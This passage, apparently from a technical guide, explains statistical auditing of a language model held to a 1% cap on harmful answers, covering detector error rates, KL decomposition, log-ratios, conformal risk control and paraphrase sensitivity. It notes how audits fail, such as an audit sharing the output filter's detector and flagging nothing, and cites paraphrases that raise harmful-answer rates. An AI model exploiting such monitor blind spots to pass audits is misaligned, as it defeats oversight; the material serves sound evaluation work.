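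The labelled answers should also come from the model under test. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if harm is more common in the labelled set than in the tested answers, as long as the detector's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that these rates can differ greatly between models. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.18 for one model's answers and 1.53 for another's, where a sum of 1 is no better than chance.

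A one-point error in the detector's assumed specificity is enough to spoil a test of a 1% cap. If the developer assumes 98%, a true share of 1% comes out as 2.3% when the real specificity is 97%, and as −0.3% when it is 99%. The worst case is an audit that uses the same detector as the product's output filter. If the filter removes everything the detector flags, the audit will flag nothing, however many harmful answers the detector has missed.

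### Separating the cap from the distortion

An audit has to separate the divergence that the cap makes unavoidable from avoidable errors in the acceptable opinions. The chain rule for KL divergence does so exactly. With a single harmful answer, survey share *h* and model share *s*, forward KL is

$$\underbrace{h\ln\frac{h}{s}+(1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-s}}_{\text{due to the cap}}+\underbrace{(1-h)\sum_{x\in G}p(x\mid G)\ln\frac{p(x\mid G)}{q(x\mid G)}}_{\text{within the acceptable remainder}}$$

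Here *p*(*x* | *G*) is an opinion's share among acceptable answers only. Multiple harmful answers add a third term of the same form. Suppose a developer audits two models that both meet the cap on the survey question. One stays close to the ideal shares, and the other is skewed towards A. The detector in the last row flags 80% of H and 25% of D, as in the earlier example of detector errors.

| | Ideal | Close fit | Skewed fit |
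|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 45% | 54% |
| B | 27% | 26% | 27% |
| C | 18% | 18% | 14% |
| D | 9% | 10% | 4% |
| H | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Forward KL, total | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.227 |
| Due to the cap | 0.195 | 0.195 | 0.195 |
| Within the acceptable remainder | 0 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| Ratio of A to D | 5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Log-ratio of A to D, relative to the survey | 0 | −0.11 | +0.99 |
| Log-ratio of C to D, relative to the survey | 0 | −0.11 | +0.56 |
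| Answers flagged by the detector | 3.1% | 3.3% | 1.8% |

Total KL is a poor way to choose between models because a lower H raises the part due to the cap. A model with H at 0.6% and perfect proportions among the acceptable opinions has a total of 0.252, higher than the skewed fit's 0.227. The remainder alone is zero for that model and 0.032 for the skewed fit.

The remainder term can be small even when a rare opinion has nearly disappeared, so the audit should also report log-ratios for pairs of opinions. The log-ratio is the natural logarithm of the model's ratio between two opinions divided by the survey's ratio. Zero means the two opinions have kept their proportion, +0.69 means the ratio has doubled, and −0.69 means it has halved. The skewed fit has a log-ratio of +0.99 for A and D, a large distortion that makes their ratio about 2.7 times the survey's.

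Counting flagged answers would lead the developer to choose the wrong model. Both models give H 1% of the time, but the detector flags the skewed fit just over half as often because that model gives fewer answers of D for the detector to misjudge. The Rogan–Gladen correction makes the comparison more misleading if the developer assumes a specificity of 98% for both models, since it then estimates H at 1.7% for the close fit and −0.3% for the skewed one. A developer who chooses models by flag counts will tend to select those that suppress D.

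For free-text answers, the developer has to estimate these shares from samples labelled by opinion. The standard error of the log-ratio of A to D is approximately the square root of 1/*n*_A + 1/*n*_D, where *n*_A and *n*_D are the numbers of answers stating A and D. With 299 answers, the 95% interval for the ratio of A to D runs from about 7.5 to 24 for the skewed fit, which excludes the survey's ratio of 5. For the close fit it runs from 3.0 to 6.7, which is too wide to show whether the proportions are right. Small samples also bias estimates of KL upward. With four acceptable opinions and 299 answers, even a perfect model would show a divergence of about 0.005 among them.

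More draws from the model can't remove the survey's sampling error. If 1,000 people answered, 400 chose A and 80 chose D, so the public's true ratio of A to D could be anywhere from 3.9 to 6.4. A model ratio within that range may not be a distortion.

If a model generates people as well as answers, the audit should also compare each group's share of the simulated public with its share in the survey. In the earlier example, a cap on the total shrank one group from 30% of the simulated public to 24.4%. The odds that a simulated person belonged to that group fell by a quarter, but the KL divergence between the two sets of group sizes was only 0.008. If the developer has fixed the group sizes, the overall ratio of A to D should change, and the audit has to calculate the log-ratios within each group.

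### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a method for choosing a system's settings, such as the strictness of an output filter, from test results. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start with *n* examples and a loss for each, here 1 if the system shows a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Their rule selects the most lenient setting λ for which

$$\frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le c$$

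where *R̂*(λ) is the average loss on the examples, *B* is the largest possible loss and *c* is the cap. They prove that the expected loss on the next example is then no higher than *c*.

For a 1% cap, the rule needs 99 examples without harm, compared with 299 for the exact test, because its guarantee is weaker. It limits the average over all the sets of examples the developer might have drawn, but any one set may lead to a setting that exceeds the cap. With 999 examples, the rule allows nine harmful answers, although the exact 95% upper limit for that result is about 1.6%. Angelopoulos and colleagues used the method to limit missed tumor tissue in medical images to 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points. If the results followed a normal curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit.

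The guarantee also averages over prompts, so it has the same weakness as an average cap on a questionnaire. Angelopoulos and colleagues address this by finding a setting for each risk separately and using the strictest. For a questionnaire, each question would count as a separate risk with its own examples.

The proof assumes that the examples and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one pool. The loss must also have a maximum, and a stricter setting must never increase the loss on any example. A filter that replaces rejected answers with refusals meets this last condition, but one that draws a new answer may not, because at a stricter setting it might wrongly reject an acceptable answer and replace it with a harmful one that the detector misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule can fail badly in such cases,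 and suggest replacing each example's loss with its highest loss at that setting or any stricter one.

Two newer papers relax the condition. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies on stability, which roughly means that leaving out one example hardly changes the selected setting. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that with *m* possible settings and *n* examples, the excess over the limit is on the order of √(ln *m*/*n*). For 20 settings and 1,000 examples, that is about 5 percentage points, ignoring constant factors, which is far too much for a 1% cap. It is simplest to choose the filter's setting with conformal risk control, then test the finished system with new draws and an exact limit.

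### Why a pass does not carry over to other prompts

All these guarantees apply to the prompts that the developer tested, or to the pool they came from. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that their guarantee weakens as new cases differ more from the examples. If the mix of prompts shifts by one percentage point in total variation, the harmful share can rise by as much as one point, which would double a 1% rate.

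Ordinary rewording can do more damage than that. Angell and colleagues had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to get around the safety training of the models they tested. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated chance of about one in eight million of giving a harmful answer when asked about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 28% chance when a paraphrase asked for the leading method of encouraging xenophobic stances. That paraphrase was the worst of the 25, and requests for harmful help differ from survey questions, so a capped survey model may well be steadier. Even so, 299 clean draws on one wording of a question are no evidence about how the model will answer another wording.

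The same study found that Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests when it always chose the most probable next token, and gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests when 10,000 answers were drawn at random for each. Errors by the judge that flags harmful answers may account for part of that increase. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

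To test a range of wordings, the developer should sample them at random from those users are likely to type. If the model answers each of 299 random wordings once and no answer is harmful, the result supports a 1% cap on the probability of a harmful answer averaged over wordings, but it doesn't show that every wording meets the cap. With lettered answers, a stronger test is easy because the developer can read the probability of H for each wording. If 59 random wordings all meet the cap, the developer can be 95% confident that at least 95% of wordings do. If 299 all meet it, that share rises to at least 99%.

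Forecasts can extend a test to more prompts of the same kind, but not to different kinds of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest probabilities of harm in a small test to predict the highest among up to a thousand times as many requests. Angell and colleagues made similar predictions from 30% of their paraphrases and found them accurate on the other 70%. They split the paraphrases at random, so versions of the same request would usually have appeared in both parts, and the result is weak evidence about new subjects. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that prompts that are rare in testing can become common in use, especially when people search for them deliberately. A developer who adds a question, changes the system's instructions or retrains the model therefore needs new draws,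 for the acceptable opinions as well as for H.
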